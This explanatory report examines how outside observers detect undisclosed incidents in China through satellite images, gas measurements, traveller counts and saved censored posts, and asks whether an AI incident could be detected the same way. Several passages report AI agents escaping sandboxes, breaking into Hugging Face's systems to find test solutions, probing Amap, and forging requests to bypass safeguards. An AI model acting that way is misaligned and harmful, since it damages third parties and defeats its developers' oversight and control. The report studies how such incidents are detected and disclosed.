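# How outside observers detect incidents that China does not disclose, and whether they could detect an AI incident

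## What an outsider needs in order to detect an undisclosed incident

Outsiders do not know whether China has had an AI incident like the one at the American company Hugging Face in July 2026, partly because incidents there "might not be publicly reported". Scott Singer, who jointly runs a programme on Chinese AI at a Washington think tank, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made this point to Reuters for its September 2026 review of Chinese AI research, published in The Straits Times as *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme*. In the July incident, an AI agent (a model that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line) escaped its sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to keep it away from other systems, during a test at the developer OpenAI. It then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, apparently to find solutions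 to the test. Hugging Face announced the attack without naming its source, and OpenAI admitted the following week that the agent was its own, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *OpenAI autonomous AI agent escaped security test and hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Governments, journalists, scientists and hobbyists abroad have often learnt of outbreaks, industrial accidents, emissions and secret construction in China that the authorities had not announced. They have used satellite images, saved social media posts, leaked papers, personal contacts and routine administrative records. Here, an undisclosed incident is a harmful or dangerous event that those responsible, or the authorities, know of and have not made public. This excludes events that nobody has noticed yet, though events involving AI agents may go unnoticed for a long time.

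### From trace to confirmation

An outsider can learn about an undisclosed incident only from a trace, meaning any effect of it that can be observed from outside, such as an image, a gas, a post, a document or a log entry. Someone has to collect the trace, and because many traces do not last, the camera or log often has to be running already. Detection means noticing from the trace that something happened. Attribution means establishing who or what caused it. Confirmation means that the responsible party acknowledges it or that someone proves it without that acknowledgment. If the responsible party denies the incident, the outsider needs stronger evidence than it took to raise the question.

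A method can succeed at one of these steps and fail at the next. In the autumn of 2017, air-monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope that does not occur in nature. Scientists traced the winds back to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. Rosatom, the state company that runs the plant, denied any release from it. The measurements showed that a release had taken place and roughly where, but more air sampling in Europe could not make Rosatom admit to it.

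Outsiders learned a little more in an AI case from China. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国AI代理被指首现“失控”行为 官方提守牢AI安全底线* reports that Swarmchasers, an international group of AI safety researchers, published findings on 14 October 2026 about agents that seemed to be running on the cloud service of the Chinese company Tencent. The group wrote that between 28 September and 8 October these agents got out of their sandbox and repeatedly tried to extract information from Amap, Alibaba's mapping service. On 16 October Tencent's AI division confirmed part of this, writing that third-party models on its platform had browsed the web in unexpected ways but that it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination.

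So someone collected a trace, and Tencent, on whose machines the agents ran, acknowledged something within two days. It did not make clear whose models the agents used. The episode was also much milder than the one at Hugging Face, since Swarmchasers found no evidence that the agents beat Amap's main defences against bots. It leaves Singer's question open, although the timing is awkward for anyone who was reassured by the absence of reports. The Star's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters article, is dated 29 September, one day after the first attempt on Amap.

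### Who keeps the secret, and from whom

Silence in China comes in three forms, and they call for different methods.

If local officials hide an event from Beijing, the central government is an outsider too. A foreign embassy that asks the Foreign Ministry may get a sincere denial, and Beijing may learn of the event from a report published abroad. If Beijing knows and stays silent, the leadership learns nothing new from publicity abroad, and outsiders have to rely on evidence beyond the censors' reach or on people willing to take a personal risk. A company may also report an incident to the regulator, as the law requires, without anyone telling the public. In that case no one has broken a rule or covered anything up, so no one has the guilty conscience that prompts many leaks.

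For AI developers, this last form already has a legal channel. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures on 11 September 2025, and they took effect on 1 November. They apply to "network operators", meaning the owners and managers of networks and companies that provide services over them. On any ordinary reading, this includes AI developers. A cybersecurity incident is an event that harms networks, information systems or their data and has a negative effect on the state, society or the economy. The cause may be an attack, a software defect or human error.

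The deadlines are short. The table combines two law firms' accounts, Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* and Hunton's *China Issues New Rules for Cybersecurity Incident Reporting*.

| Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Time allowed for passing major incidents to the national level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators of critical information infrastructure | The department that oversees the infrastructure, and the police | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
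| Central state bodies and units directly under them | The body's own cyberspace office | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| All other network operators | The provincial cyberspace administration | 4 hours | 1 hour |

In its first report, the operator must give its name, the system affected, the time and place, the harm and the measures taken. It may send an analysis of the causes, possible attackers and the vulnerabilities they exploited a little later, and it must send the regulator a full account, including lessons learnt, within 30 days of the end of the incident. For a major incident at an ordinary company, the national regulator should have the basic facts about five hours after the company does, while an outsider may need months to reconstruct them.

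All of this information goes up to the authorities. None of the fourteen sections in China Law Library's full English text of the *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* requires an operator or an official to inform the public. None forbids an operator from doing so either, though incidents involving state secrets follow separate rules. The public heard of the Hugging Face attack from the victim before OpenAI published its own account. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute who writes the newsletter *AI Under Heaven*, considers disclosure of an AI incident by either the developer or the victim less reliable under the Chinese rules.

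Many AI incidents might not reach even the regulator. The Measures sort incidents into four grades, and Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, a guide by a Chinese law firm, applies the reporting duty to the top three. An incident at an ordinary company reaches the lowest of those three if, for example, it leaks the personal information of more than a million people or causes a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan. Latham & Watkins read the duty as covering every grade, but the translated text limits it to the top three, as Zhong Lun does. On that reading, if an agent evaded its controls in training and set its developer back a week, the incident would probably, and legally, go unreported. It is less clear whether the duty would cover a Chinese agent that broke into a foreign company's servers, because the Measures define an incident by harm to the Chinese state,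 society or economy. Hunton mention one rule with reach abroad, which applies when the incident affects data transferred out of China.

The rules give operators reasons both to report incidents and not to. An operator whose late, false or missing report leads to serious harm faces heavier punishment, officials who fail to pass reports on are also liable, and an operator that took precautions and reported on time may receive a reduced penalty or none. These clauses suggest that the drafters expected concealment by both operators and officials. But new police rules in force since 1 October 2026 single out companies with past security incidents for priority inspection, according to The National Law Review's *China Issues New Rules on Cyberspace Security Inspection* (2026). This gives a manager who is unsure whether an event meets the reporting threshold a reason to decide that it does not.

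No comprehensive federal rule guarantees that the American public will hear of such incidents either, Colville points out. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies issued ten practices for incidents in AI training and testing, which The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes as voluntary. Under these practices, developers should meet existing legal reporting duties, voluntarily share other cases and near-misses with the government, and tell the public "where appropriate". American companies have not always disclosed incidents promptly. Homeland Security News Wire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer conceded to an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company should have told the government sooner that its agents had entered official websites without authorisation.

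The United States and China differ here mostly in the conditions surrounding the law. American developers face an inquisitive press, employees who resign and talk, and victims who are free to publish. Colville writes that many Chinese developers have no whistleblower policy.

### Four types of AI incident

An outbreak puts people in hospital and a chemical explosion leaves a crater, but an AI incident may do neither. The evidence it leaves depends on how far its effects reach.

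A physical AI incident has visible effects, such as a crash or a fleet of stalled vehicles, so outsiders can detect it with the methods they use for other accidents. In March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, seconds after the driver had taken over from its driver-assistance system, and three students died. Nobody could dispute that the crash happened, because a wreck on a public road brings police, ambulance crews, relatives and passers-by with phones. How far the system was to blame is disputed. Attribution is harder than detection because a photograph of a wreck does not show what the software was doing.

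In a network AI incident, a system acts on computers that belong to someone other than its developer. The Hugging Face incident is a severe example, and the attempts on Amap are a mild one. The agent leaves traces in the logs of the machines it reaches, and its developer cannot delete them. But the owner of those machines decides whether anyone else sees the logs, so the chance of outside detection depends heavily on whether the victim is in Shanghai or New York.

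A product AI incident is a failure that users of a released model or service can see for themselves. In August 2026, the American start-up Frontier Security tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, in a sandbox that mistakenly allowed access to some websites, including GitHub, where programmers store and share code. The model went straight to GitHub, Colville reports. The incident was minor, since the sandbox allowed the access and nobody was harmed. But unlike with other types of incident, anyone who doubts Frontier Security's account can recreate the conditions and check. If a model is open-weight, meaning that its developer has published its parameters so that anyone can run it, the developer cannot prevent such checks by withdrawing the model.

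An internal AI incident stays within the developer's own systems. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, disclosed in September 2026 that agents in its training system had tried to forge user requests and bypass safeguards, and that it had tightened access controls in response. DeepSeek held the logs and chose to write about them. An outsider has nothing to collect from this type of incident unless the developer publishes, an employee talks or an intruder copies the files.

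An incident can change type. The Hugging Face attack was an internal incident until the agent escaped the sandbox. If the sandbox had held, only OpenAI would have had a record of the attempt.

### Yardsticks for the methods

Four yardsticks allow a comparison between methods as different as air sampling and reading procurement notices.

Detection lag is the time between an incident and the first credible outside report of it. For the agents on Tencent's cloud, the lag was sixteen days from the first attempt on Amap and six days from the last. It is better to count from the start, because damage accumulates from then. A lag of weeks may be tolerable for a construction site in the desert, but it may be far too long for an agent that can copy credentials and move to another machine.

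False alarms matter more when incidents are rarer. Suppose that one AI developer in a thousand has a serious incident in a given month, and that a method detects every incident but also flags 1 per cent of the developers that had none. It would produce about ten false alarms for each real incident. Actual false-alarm rates are hard to find because people who investigate a suspicion and find nothing seldom publish the result, so a method's well-known successes make it look more reliable than it is.

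An attribution is stronger when it is more specific and would better withstand a denial. One method may identify only a region, another a company, and another a cause. The US practices define an AI control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary told it to take, but in the victim's logs such an agent may look exactly like one sent by a hacker. Without the developer's records, an outsider can often show that an intrusion occurred but not that it was an accident.

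The last criterion is how easily the observed party can stop the method from working. Deleting a post is easy, hiding a large building from satellites is hard, and keeping a gas from spreading on the wind is harder still. With AI agents, the most effective countermeasure is also good safety practice. Tencent responded to the Swarmchasers report by announcing stricter controls on network access and closer monitoring of agents. If these work, fewer agents will reach other people's computers, and those that misbehave will do so where only Tencent and its customers can see.

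## Satellite images and measurements taken from abroad

Outsiders have used satellite images and measurements taken abroad to find missile silos in the Gansu desert, trace a banned chemical to two Chinese provinces and estimate the size of an epidemic from three sick travellers. They have also made serious mistakes, such as when a team in Boston misread full hospital car parks as a sign of an early outbreak.

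### How analysts read an image

A satellite's resolution and revisit rate limit what an analyst can see. Resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers, and revisit rate is how often the satellite photographs the same place. Improving one usually worsens the other, because a camera that picks out fine detail photographs a small area. The American company Planet had more than 200 satellites in 2021 and claimed to photograph all the land on Earth every day (Milonopoulos and Lin-Greenberg, 2021, *Commercial satellites — not US intelligence — revealed China’s missile program*). Most of its images have a resolution of about 3 metres, so a car is roughly one pixel and a large shed is clearly visible. An image sharp enough to count cars covers only about 80 square kilometres, and someone usually has to choose where to take it.

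Analysts learn most from comparing images of one place over time, which can show that a pit has appeared or a barge has left. They also look for signatures, which are features whose purpose they already know from another site. Chinese military construction suits this method because its layouts and dimensions increasingly follow standard patterns, as Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*. They work at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group that publishes yearly estimates of nuclear arsenals.

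Even a good image leaves many questions unanswered. *What Satellite Images Don't Tell Us* (Ayoush, 2026) gives the example of Chinese bases opposite Ladakh, in the Himalayas, where the buildings were clearly military but the images did not show which troops used them. Analysts matched ridgelines and roads in Chinese state television footage to the satellite view, which let them place regular ground troops, rather than border guards, at one of the sites. They could not assume that regular troops used every similar building.

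Government analysts train for months, and a colleague checks their work before release. Analysts outside government had no comparable training or review in 2019, according to *Raising standards*, by the imagery analyst Allison Puccioni and her co-author Ashdown. They warned that the public and many editors take satellite pictures for objective truth and overlook how much interpretation is involved.

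### The missile silo fields

In 2021 Decker Eveleth, a former fellow at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, spent weeks with his colleague Jeffrey Lewis searching satellite images from Planet of north-western China. Near the city of Yumen they found about 120 construction sites, spaced some 3 kilometres apart, many of them under large domes. The domes hid the work underneath, but the two men recognised them as shelters China had used over missile silos at Jilantai, a training area in Inner Mongolia. Parts of the silos there had been visible outside the shelters.

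Lewis and Eveleth, in *Chinese ICBM Silos*, measured the whole field at about 1,800 square kilometres, an area that takes more than twenty high-resolution images to cover. Nobody had a reason to order those images before knowing that the field was there. Lewis and Eveleth conclude that only frequent images of wide areas could have revealed it. The Washington Post's *China is building more than 100 new missile silos in its western desert* (2021) first reported the field on 30 June. Lewis and Eveleth initially dated the start of construction to early 2021, but moved it to March 2020 after checking older images. The detection lag was therefore about fifteen months, although most of the building took place in the last five.

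The next two finds came within six weeks. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) spotted a second field near Hami, in Xinjiang, 380 kilometres from the first. FAS's *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field* describes 14 domes, cleared soil for another 19 and the outline of a grid with room for about 110 silos. Work there had begun only that March, so the field was detected in under five months. The Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* records that a US Air Force institute publicised a third field, at Hanggin Banner in Inner Mongolia, on 12 August. Once analysts knew what a field looked like, they could find others quickly. The early estimates also held up. In July 2026 Kristensen and colleagues counted 120, 110 and 90 silos, 320 in all.

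China did not confirm this. Its Foreign Ministry did not answer the Post's questions, and Kristensen and Korda (2021) had to address the suggestion that the sites were windmills. Five years later, the government had neither denied the fields nor done much to acknowledge them. The closest thing to confirmation came from US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear arsenal and all but endorsed the finding on Twitter after the Hami report. Milonopoulos and Lin-Greenberg think the command had probably known of the sites for a long time and kept quiet to protect its sources, or to avoid pressure for a harder line on China. Press reports may therefore be a poor guide to how long a foreign government took to detect something.

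Satellite images show less about what is inside the silos. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 of them with missiles. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, did not find enough evidence in commercial images to corroborate this and suggested that the Pentagon was relying on agents or intercepted communications. By July, his team had searched several companies' images and still seen no widespread loading, though it may have happened between satellite passes.

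One episode at Yumen comes close to an undisclosed incident. In April and May 2024, the FAS team saw camouflage structures over more than 30 silos. The structures were too low for loading missiles, so the team suspected maintenance. US intelligence had reported that corruption in the rocket forces left silos with faulty lids, and replacing a lid means leaving a silo open for a long time. Kristensen and colleagues think lid replacement is the likely explanation. The images showed only covers going up and coming down, so without the intelligence reports the team could not have distinguished repairs made necessary by corruption from routine maintenance.

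### The submarine at Wuchang

Analysts have much less time to detect an accident than a construction project. Tom Shugart, a retired US Navy submarine officer at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noticed unusual activity at the Wuchang shipyard near Wuhan in the summer of 2024, after a crane's shadow caught his eye. An image from 29 May showed a submarine moored where the yard usually fits out new boats. On 13 June, crane barges surrounded the spot. The War Zone's *Odd activity at Chinese submarine shipyard draws interest*, which followed up his posts in July, found four barges there from at least 12 to 17 June and none by early July. It could not rule out an ordinary explanation.

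In late September, unnamed US officials told The Wall Street Journal that the submarine had sunk beside the pier. *New Chinese nuclear attack submarine sank, U.S. official says*, from CBS News, then reported a US military official's statement that it had probably happened in May or June. It also describes an image from 15 June that appears to show a submarine wholly or partly under the surface, with floating booms around it to contain leaks. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said he was not familiar with the matter. The public first heard suspicions about a month after the sinking, but confirmation took more than three months and came from anonymous officials of a rival government.

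The officials also corrected the open-source account. Shugart had assumed the boat was a conventionally powered one of a familiar class, but the officials described it as the first of a new nuclear-powered class, according to The War Zone's *China’s New Nuclear Submarine Sank During Mysterious Incident In Wuhan* (2024). Others have doubted this correction. The Lowy Institute's *Chinese subs American spies both get sinking feeling* questioned whether a submarine could sink in such shallow water and noted that the yard was not known for nuclear vessels. Kirchberger and Carlson, in *Neither Fish nor Fowl*, judged the boat too small for an ordinary nuclear attack submarine and proposed that it carried a small reactor to charge its batteries. They left open whether an accident had happened at all.

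I think the evidence that the submarine sank is strong, because the barges, booms and submerged shape all fit that explanation and US officials had other sources. But the facts that matter most to the people of Wuhan remain unknown. The Journal's sources thought the submarine was "likely" carrying nuclear fuel, and they did not know whether anyone had died. They had seen no sign that Chinese officials tested the water for radiation.

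### The car parks in Wuhan

In June 2020 a team led by John Brownstein, with researchers from Harvard Medical School, Boston University and Boston Children's Hospital, posted a preprint that no journal had yet reviewed. It suggested that COVID-19 might have been spreading in Wuhan by late summer 2019, months before the first documented cases in December. The team worked with an imagery company that counted cars outside Wuhan hospitals. Counting required clear skies and noon light, because shadows hide cars, and only 108 of about 350 images were usable, according to *Satellite data suggests coronavirus may have hit China earlier*. At Tianyou Hospital they counted 171 cars on 10 October 2018 and 285 a year later.

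DW's *COVID-19 may have been spreading since August* reports a steep rise in parked cars from August 2019, based on satellite images of six hospitals taken between January 2018 and April 2020. The researchers also looked at how often people searched for "cough" and "diarrhea" on Baidu, China's main search engine. Cough searches rise every flu season, so the researchers relied on diarrhea searches, which they considered more specific to the new disease.

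Jeffrey Lewis, who found the silos a year later, checked the images. He told The Daily Beast, for *Experts doubt Trump’s new favorite report on COVID-19’s earlier origins*, that the data set left out high-resolution images showing similar surges earlier in 2019. One showed a nearly full car park at a women's and children's hospital on 31 May, before anyone believes the virus was circulating. Paul Digard, a virologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the Science Media Centre, which gathers experts' comments for journalists, that looking only at Wuhan "forces the correlation" and that cities outside the province would have made a useful control. In *Comment on “Analysis of hospital traffic and search engine data in Wuhan”*, Chen, Du and colleagues said the study used too little data, misused statistics and cherry-picked search terms.

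The number of images supports the critics. If each usable image showed one hospital, there were about 18 per hospital for 28 months. Images were most frequent in autumn 2019, the period under suspicion, and sparsest in the earlier months needed to establish what was normal. A car park also fills up for many reasons, such as a new clinic, building work next door or growing car ownership. Analysts knew from Jilantai that a dome of a certain shape covers a silo, but nobody had shown that a given number of cars outside a Wuhan hospital meant an epidemic. Crowds of vehicles outside crematoria, which satellites photographed in the 2022–23 wave, have fewer innocent explanations than full hospital car parks.

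China's Foreign Ministry called the conclusion "incredibly ridiculous", and in this case the evidence supported the ministry. Jonathan Pekar and colleagues used virus genomes to estimate, in *Science* in 2021, that the first case in the province arose between mid-October and mid-November 2019. The preprint had spread worldwide within days, and The Harvard Crimson was still reporting criticism of it the following April in *‘Misleading to the Public’*. False alarms like this make it easier for officials to dismiss later findings, including correct ones.

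### A banned gas on the wind

Instruments abroad can measure some of the gases that a country emits. CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam, destroys ozone. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required countries to end production by 2010. The concentration of CFC-11 in the air should then have fallen steadily as old foam and refrigerators leaked what was left. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the fall had slowed by about half since 2012. They calculated that annual global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, or roughly a quarter. Readings in Hawaii suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia.

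To narrow this down, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used two stations much closer to the source, Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and Hateruma in southern Japan. Instruments there measure the air many times a day. Most readings are near a smooth background level, with spikes when the wind has crossed a source. The researchers used weather data to trace where the air had been, then looked for the map of emissions that best reproduced the spikes. In May 2019 they reported, also in *Nature*, that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

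This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The stations could not detect emissions from western China, and large parts of the world have no such instruments, so the origin of the rest remained uncertain. The measurements also could not identify individual factories, so investigators had to go and ask companies directly. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group based in London, reported that 18 foam companies in ten Chinese provinces had told its investigators that they used CFC-11. The gas was cheaper than legal alternatives and made good foam.

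After Chinese authorities began inspecting foam makers, the same two stations recorded a fall in emissions. Sunyoung Park and colleagues reported in 2021 that annual emissions from eastern China were about 10,000 tonnes lower than in 2014–2017. By 2019 they were at 5,000 tonnes, below the level of a decade earlier. I know of no other case in which outsiders detected a hidden activity in China, located it and then verified its end from the same evidence. However, emissions had started to rise around 2013, and outsiders took five years to detect the rise and six to trace it to a region.

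Shock waves cross borders too, but they can be harder to interpret. Seismic stations detected two small events near China's nuclear test site on 22 June 2020. The United States has called them a nuclear test, but the international monitoring body could not explain them with confidence.

### Counting an epidemic from three travellers

A few infected travellers can also help outside observers estimate the size of an outbreak. By mid-January 2020, Chinese authorities had announced an outbreak of a new coronavirus in Wuhan, with 41 confirmed cases. Thailand had found two infected travellers from the city, and Japan had found one. On 17 January, a group at Imperial College London, including Natsuko Imai and Neil Ferguson, published an estimate of the number of cases in Wuhan based on the three found abroad.

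The reasoning needs only one formula. If N is the number of cases in Wuhan, X the number found abroad and p the chance that any one case travels abroad and is found there, then

N = X ÷ p, where p = (T ÷ C) × D.

T is the number of international travellers leaving Wuhan's airport each day, C is the number of people who use that airport, and D is the number of days between a person's infection and its detection. T ÷ C is therefore the chance that a given person flies abroad on a given day, and multiplying by D gives the chance that an infected person flies abroad before the case is detected.

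The group set T at 3,301 and C at 19 million, the population of the wider region the airport serves. They set D at 10 days, which covers five or six days of incubation and four or five days from first symptoms to detection. So p is 3,301 ÷ 19,000,000 × 10, or about 0.00174, which means that roughly one case in 576 would be detected abroad. Three cases abroad then imply about 1,730 in Wuhan. The published estimate was 1,723 cases with symptoms by 12 January, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 427 to 4,471.

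The interval is so wide because only three cases had been found abroad. The estimate also changes with the inputs, dropping to about 1,000 if the catchment is only the 11 million people of Wuhan itself and rising to about 2,160 if the window is eight days. The formula assumes that infected people were as likely to fly as anyone else and that foreign airports and hospitals missed no infected travelers. If they missed some, the true number was higher. But even the bottom of the interval was ten times the official count, so the conclusion that Wuhan had far more cases than China had reported did not depend on getting any one input right. Five days later, with seven cases abroad, the group raised its estimate to 4,000.

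The outbreak was already public, so the calculation corrected its scale. It does not show that officials were hiding the number, since they may not have known it. Using the same method to count escaped AI agents would be harder. Logs abroad might supply X, but there is no equivalent of the airport figures. Nobody knows p, the fraction of agents escaping a sandbox in China that would reach a monitored machine abroad, so a single sighting could correspond to one escape or a thousand.

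### Hiding from cameras, and losing access to them

China has long planned for foreign satellites. *China Takes Steps Against Imagery Reconnaissance* (Aftergood, 2008) describes a US government study that concluded from Chinese sources that China's armed forces knew some key specifications of American satellites and were training in camouflage and deception. China may also build things to mislead satellites. In earlier decades it dug shallow holes and disguised them as silos. Lewis suspects that many of the new silos will stay empty, as in a shell game, in which case China would not mind satellites seeing them.

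Publishing a finding can also prompt a country to hide the evidence that observers rely on. In 2013 Western media reported, on the basis of images, that warm water was flowing from a North Korean reactor through a cooling line, a sign that it was running. Puccioni and Ashdown note that North Korea then tried to hide the line. Images can also be faked. Puccioni and Ashdown recall that in 2014 Russia's Defence Ministry presented altered satellite images to blame Ukraine for shooting down a Malaysian airliner, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking the DF Express* warns that AI-generated material is now common on social media. The same guide reports that China has narrowed foreign access to academic databases, which analysts use to interpret satellite images.

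Access to satellite images depends on companies and on the governments that license them, which can limit the resolution, the areas on sale and the customers. In March 2025, while Ukraine was at war, the United States suspended its access to commercial images supplied through an American government programme. A researcher studying China has even less claim to such access. A complete cut-off is becoming less likely as more countries have imaging companies, though some of those companies are Chinese.

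### What a data centre looks like from above

Large AI models run in data centres, which are easy to find in satellite images. Construction takes many months and involves cleared land, long halls, a substation and power lines. Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the halls also need rows of cooling units on the roof or alongside. In November 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, launched a database of large AI data centres. Its staff estimate a site's power capacity from the type and number of cooling units in satellite images and check the result against permits and company statements. They began with American sites. An analyst could use the same method in China but would often have fewer public documents to check the estimates against.

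An incident might show up as a change in a data centre's activity rather than its capacity, and heat is the best clue to activity. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American legal campaign group, published aerial thermal images of the AI company xAI's data centre in Memphis. They showed 33 gas turbines giving off heat, although the city's mayor had said that only 15 were on. But campaigners cannot fly over a data centre in Inner Mongolia to take such images, and a site that draws its power from the grid has no turbines to observe.

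The two American Landsat satellites, whose images are free, measure heat in pixels 100 metres wide. Together they pass over each place every eight days, though clouds can block the view. A big data centre fills only a handful of pixels, so analysts might notice that a site of several hundred megawatts had gone cold for a month but would probably miss a two-day stoppage. Sharper commercial images could show that a cooling tower had stopped giving off steam, but many sites have no towers, and steam is hard to see in warm, dry weather. Outside observers have had limited success with Chinese nuclear reactors. Kristensen and colleagues report that possible steam from a new reactor at Xiapu in October 2023 suggested that it had started up. At the beginning of 2026 it was still unclear whether the reactor was supplying the grid.

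If an analyst saw a data centre go cold, the operator might have finished a training run, replaced its chips, or lost its power supply or a customer. One building often serves several customers, so the analyst might not even know which company was affected, just as images of the bases opposite Ladakh did not show who occupied them. Shutdowns for ordinary reasons must be far more common than shutdowns after an AI incident, and the two look the same from above. An image would still be useful to someone with another lead. If an employee claimed that a company had switched off a particular site for three weeks in May, thermal images might contradict the claim or make it more credible.

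A fire or an explosion at a data centre would be visible, as at any other industrial site. An agent that evades its controls causes no damage that a camera can record, and the developer may not need to switch anything off. The developer can stop one training run and start another on the same machines within minutes, so the building stays just as hot. When DeepSeek found its agents trying to bypass safeguards, it tightened access controls, which would not show up in satellite images.

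## Social media posts saved before deletion

People who live near an accident or work in a crowded hospital often post about what they see before officials decide whether to keep it quiet. These posts may stay up for only a few minutes, so outsiders need to copy them before they disappear. Since 2011, several research groups have run programs that do this automatically.

### Copying posts before censors delete them

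Researchers first choose which accounts or keywords to follow, because no outsider can copy a whole platform. A program then downloads new posts at short intervals and stores each one with its publication time. It repeatedly checks the original posts, and when one has disappeared, it records the time and the message the site shows instead.

The error message for a missing post helps to show whether censors or the user removed it. In 2012, Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, returned "post does not exist" for posts that users had deleted themselves. For some other missing posts it returned "permission denied", which suggested that Weibo still held the post but had hidden it. Zhu, Phipps and colleagues (2013), in *The Velocity of Censorship*, found no way for a user to cause the "permission denied" error, so they treated it as proof of censorship. This method undercounts censored posts, because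 some of them returned "post does not exist" instead.

Weiboscope, a project of the University of Hong Kong's journalism school, began sampling Weibo in January 2011, according to The Media Law Project (2016). *Weiboscope & WeChatscope*, by the project's founder, Fu (2016), describes a list of about 350,000 accounts with more than 1,000 followers each. Weiboscope collected almost 227 million posts in 2012, of which about 10.9 million later disappeared. The University of Hong Kong lists only 86,083 of the missing posts, less than 1 per cent, with the "permission denied" error. Users or censors may have removed the rest.

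Zhu and colleagues followed only 3,567 users, all with a record of censored posts, and checked each of them once a minute from July to September 2012. On the one day when they could compare their project with Weiboscope, they caught 1,056 censored posts and Weiboscope caught 54. But a person who lives next to a chemical plant probably has neither a thousand followers nor a record of censored posts, so either project would usually see that person's post only if an account it followed reposted it. Of the deleted posts that Zhu and colleagues recorded, 82 per cent were reposts.

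They also found that about 5 per cent of the censored posts were deleted within 8 minutes, almost 30 per cent within half an hour, about 40 per cent within an hour and 90 per cent within a day. A program therefore has to visit accounts often to save these posts. If it visits an account once a day, its chance of catching a post that survives for L hours is L ÷ 24, or about 2 per cent for a post that lasts half an hour. Hourly visits raise that chance to 50 per cent, and visits every minute catch nearly every post that appears online.

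For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, sorted them into 85 topics and went back to check whether each post was still online. Including later collections, they analysed more than 11 million posts.

| Project | Whom or what it followed | Share of posts censored | Speed of deletion |
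|---|---|---|---|
| Weiboscope, 2012 | About 350,000 accounts with many followers | 0.04% with a clear censorship message; 4.8% missing for any reason | Checked too seldom to measure minutes |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2012 | 3,567 often-censored users | 4.5% with a clear censorship message; 12.8% missing for any reason | 40% within an hour, 90% within a day |
| King and colleagues, 2011–2012 | 85 topics on 1,382 sites | About 13% | Most within a day |

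The shares differ so much mainly because King and colleagues chose topics that people were already discussing, while Weiboscope collected whatever its accounts posted, on any topic.

King and colleagues also found that censors focused more on posts that could lead to protests than on criticism. When a burst of posts concerned a protest or something likely to start one, the censored share rose by 27 percentage points on average. It did not rise during bursts about government policy or other news. In Jiangsu province, posts about children with lead poisoning from battery factories disappeared after villagers gathered at a factory to demand answers. So posts about an accident may survive for a long time if nobody protests. However, the data are from 2011, and the Chinese internet has become much less free since.

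### Deletion as a signal

Changes in censorship can reveal that officials know about an event before it becomes public. King and colleagues tested this on three events that the press had not foreseen. For each, they fitted a trend to the daily share of posts censored until five days before the event, then extended it to the day itself. Before police arrested the artist Ai Weiwei in April 2011, censors removed more than twice the roughly 10 per cent of posts on the topic that the trend predicted. Deletions fell sharply before China and Vietnam announced an agreement on the South China Sea that June. The share also departed from its trend before Bo Xilai, the Communist Party chief of Chongqing, demoted his deputy Wang Lijun in February 2012, which set off the scandal that ended Bo's career.

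In all three cases the gap was larger than in any other five-day period the researchers checked. But they already knew what had happened when they looked. Someone watching 85 topics for six months would have about 3,000 five-day periods to judge. If 1 per cent of them looked odd by chance, there would be about 30 false alarms, with nothing to show which topics had real events behind them.

Deletions of posts containing a particular phrase can reveal what censors consider sensitive. At 3.25 in the morning on 27 July 2012, Weibo's censors removed 44 posts containing the words "37 people" within five minutes. The posts were two to five days old and came from unconnected users. Floods had hit Beijing the weekend before, and the city had first announced 37 deaths, then raised the figure to 77 the evening before the deletions. The censors may have been removing the outdated figure. An observer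 who saw only the deletions would have known that the death toll was sensitive but not that it had doubled.

Some apps store their banned words where outsiders can read them. The live-streaming app YY sends its list to each user's device and checks messages against it there. Researchers at Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto, learned to decode the list and have downloaded it every hour since February 2015. Citizen Lab's *Censored Contagion* (2020) reports that YY added 45 terms about the new outbreak on 31 December 2019, a day after doctors in Wuhan had warned colleagues in private messages. The terms included "unknown Wuhan pneumonia", "SARS variation" and "P4 virus lab".

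The list did not reveal the outbreak early, because Wuhan's health commission issued its first public notice about the disease on the same day. But the list came three weeks before the authorities told the public, around 20 January, that the virus spread between people. Citizen Lab concludes that social media companies were probably under government pressure from the early stages. The list showed that someone wanted to stop talk of SARS, but not whether the comparison with SARS was right, because censors also ban false comparisons.

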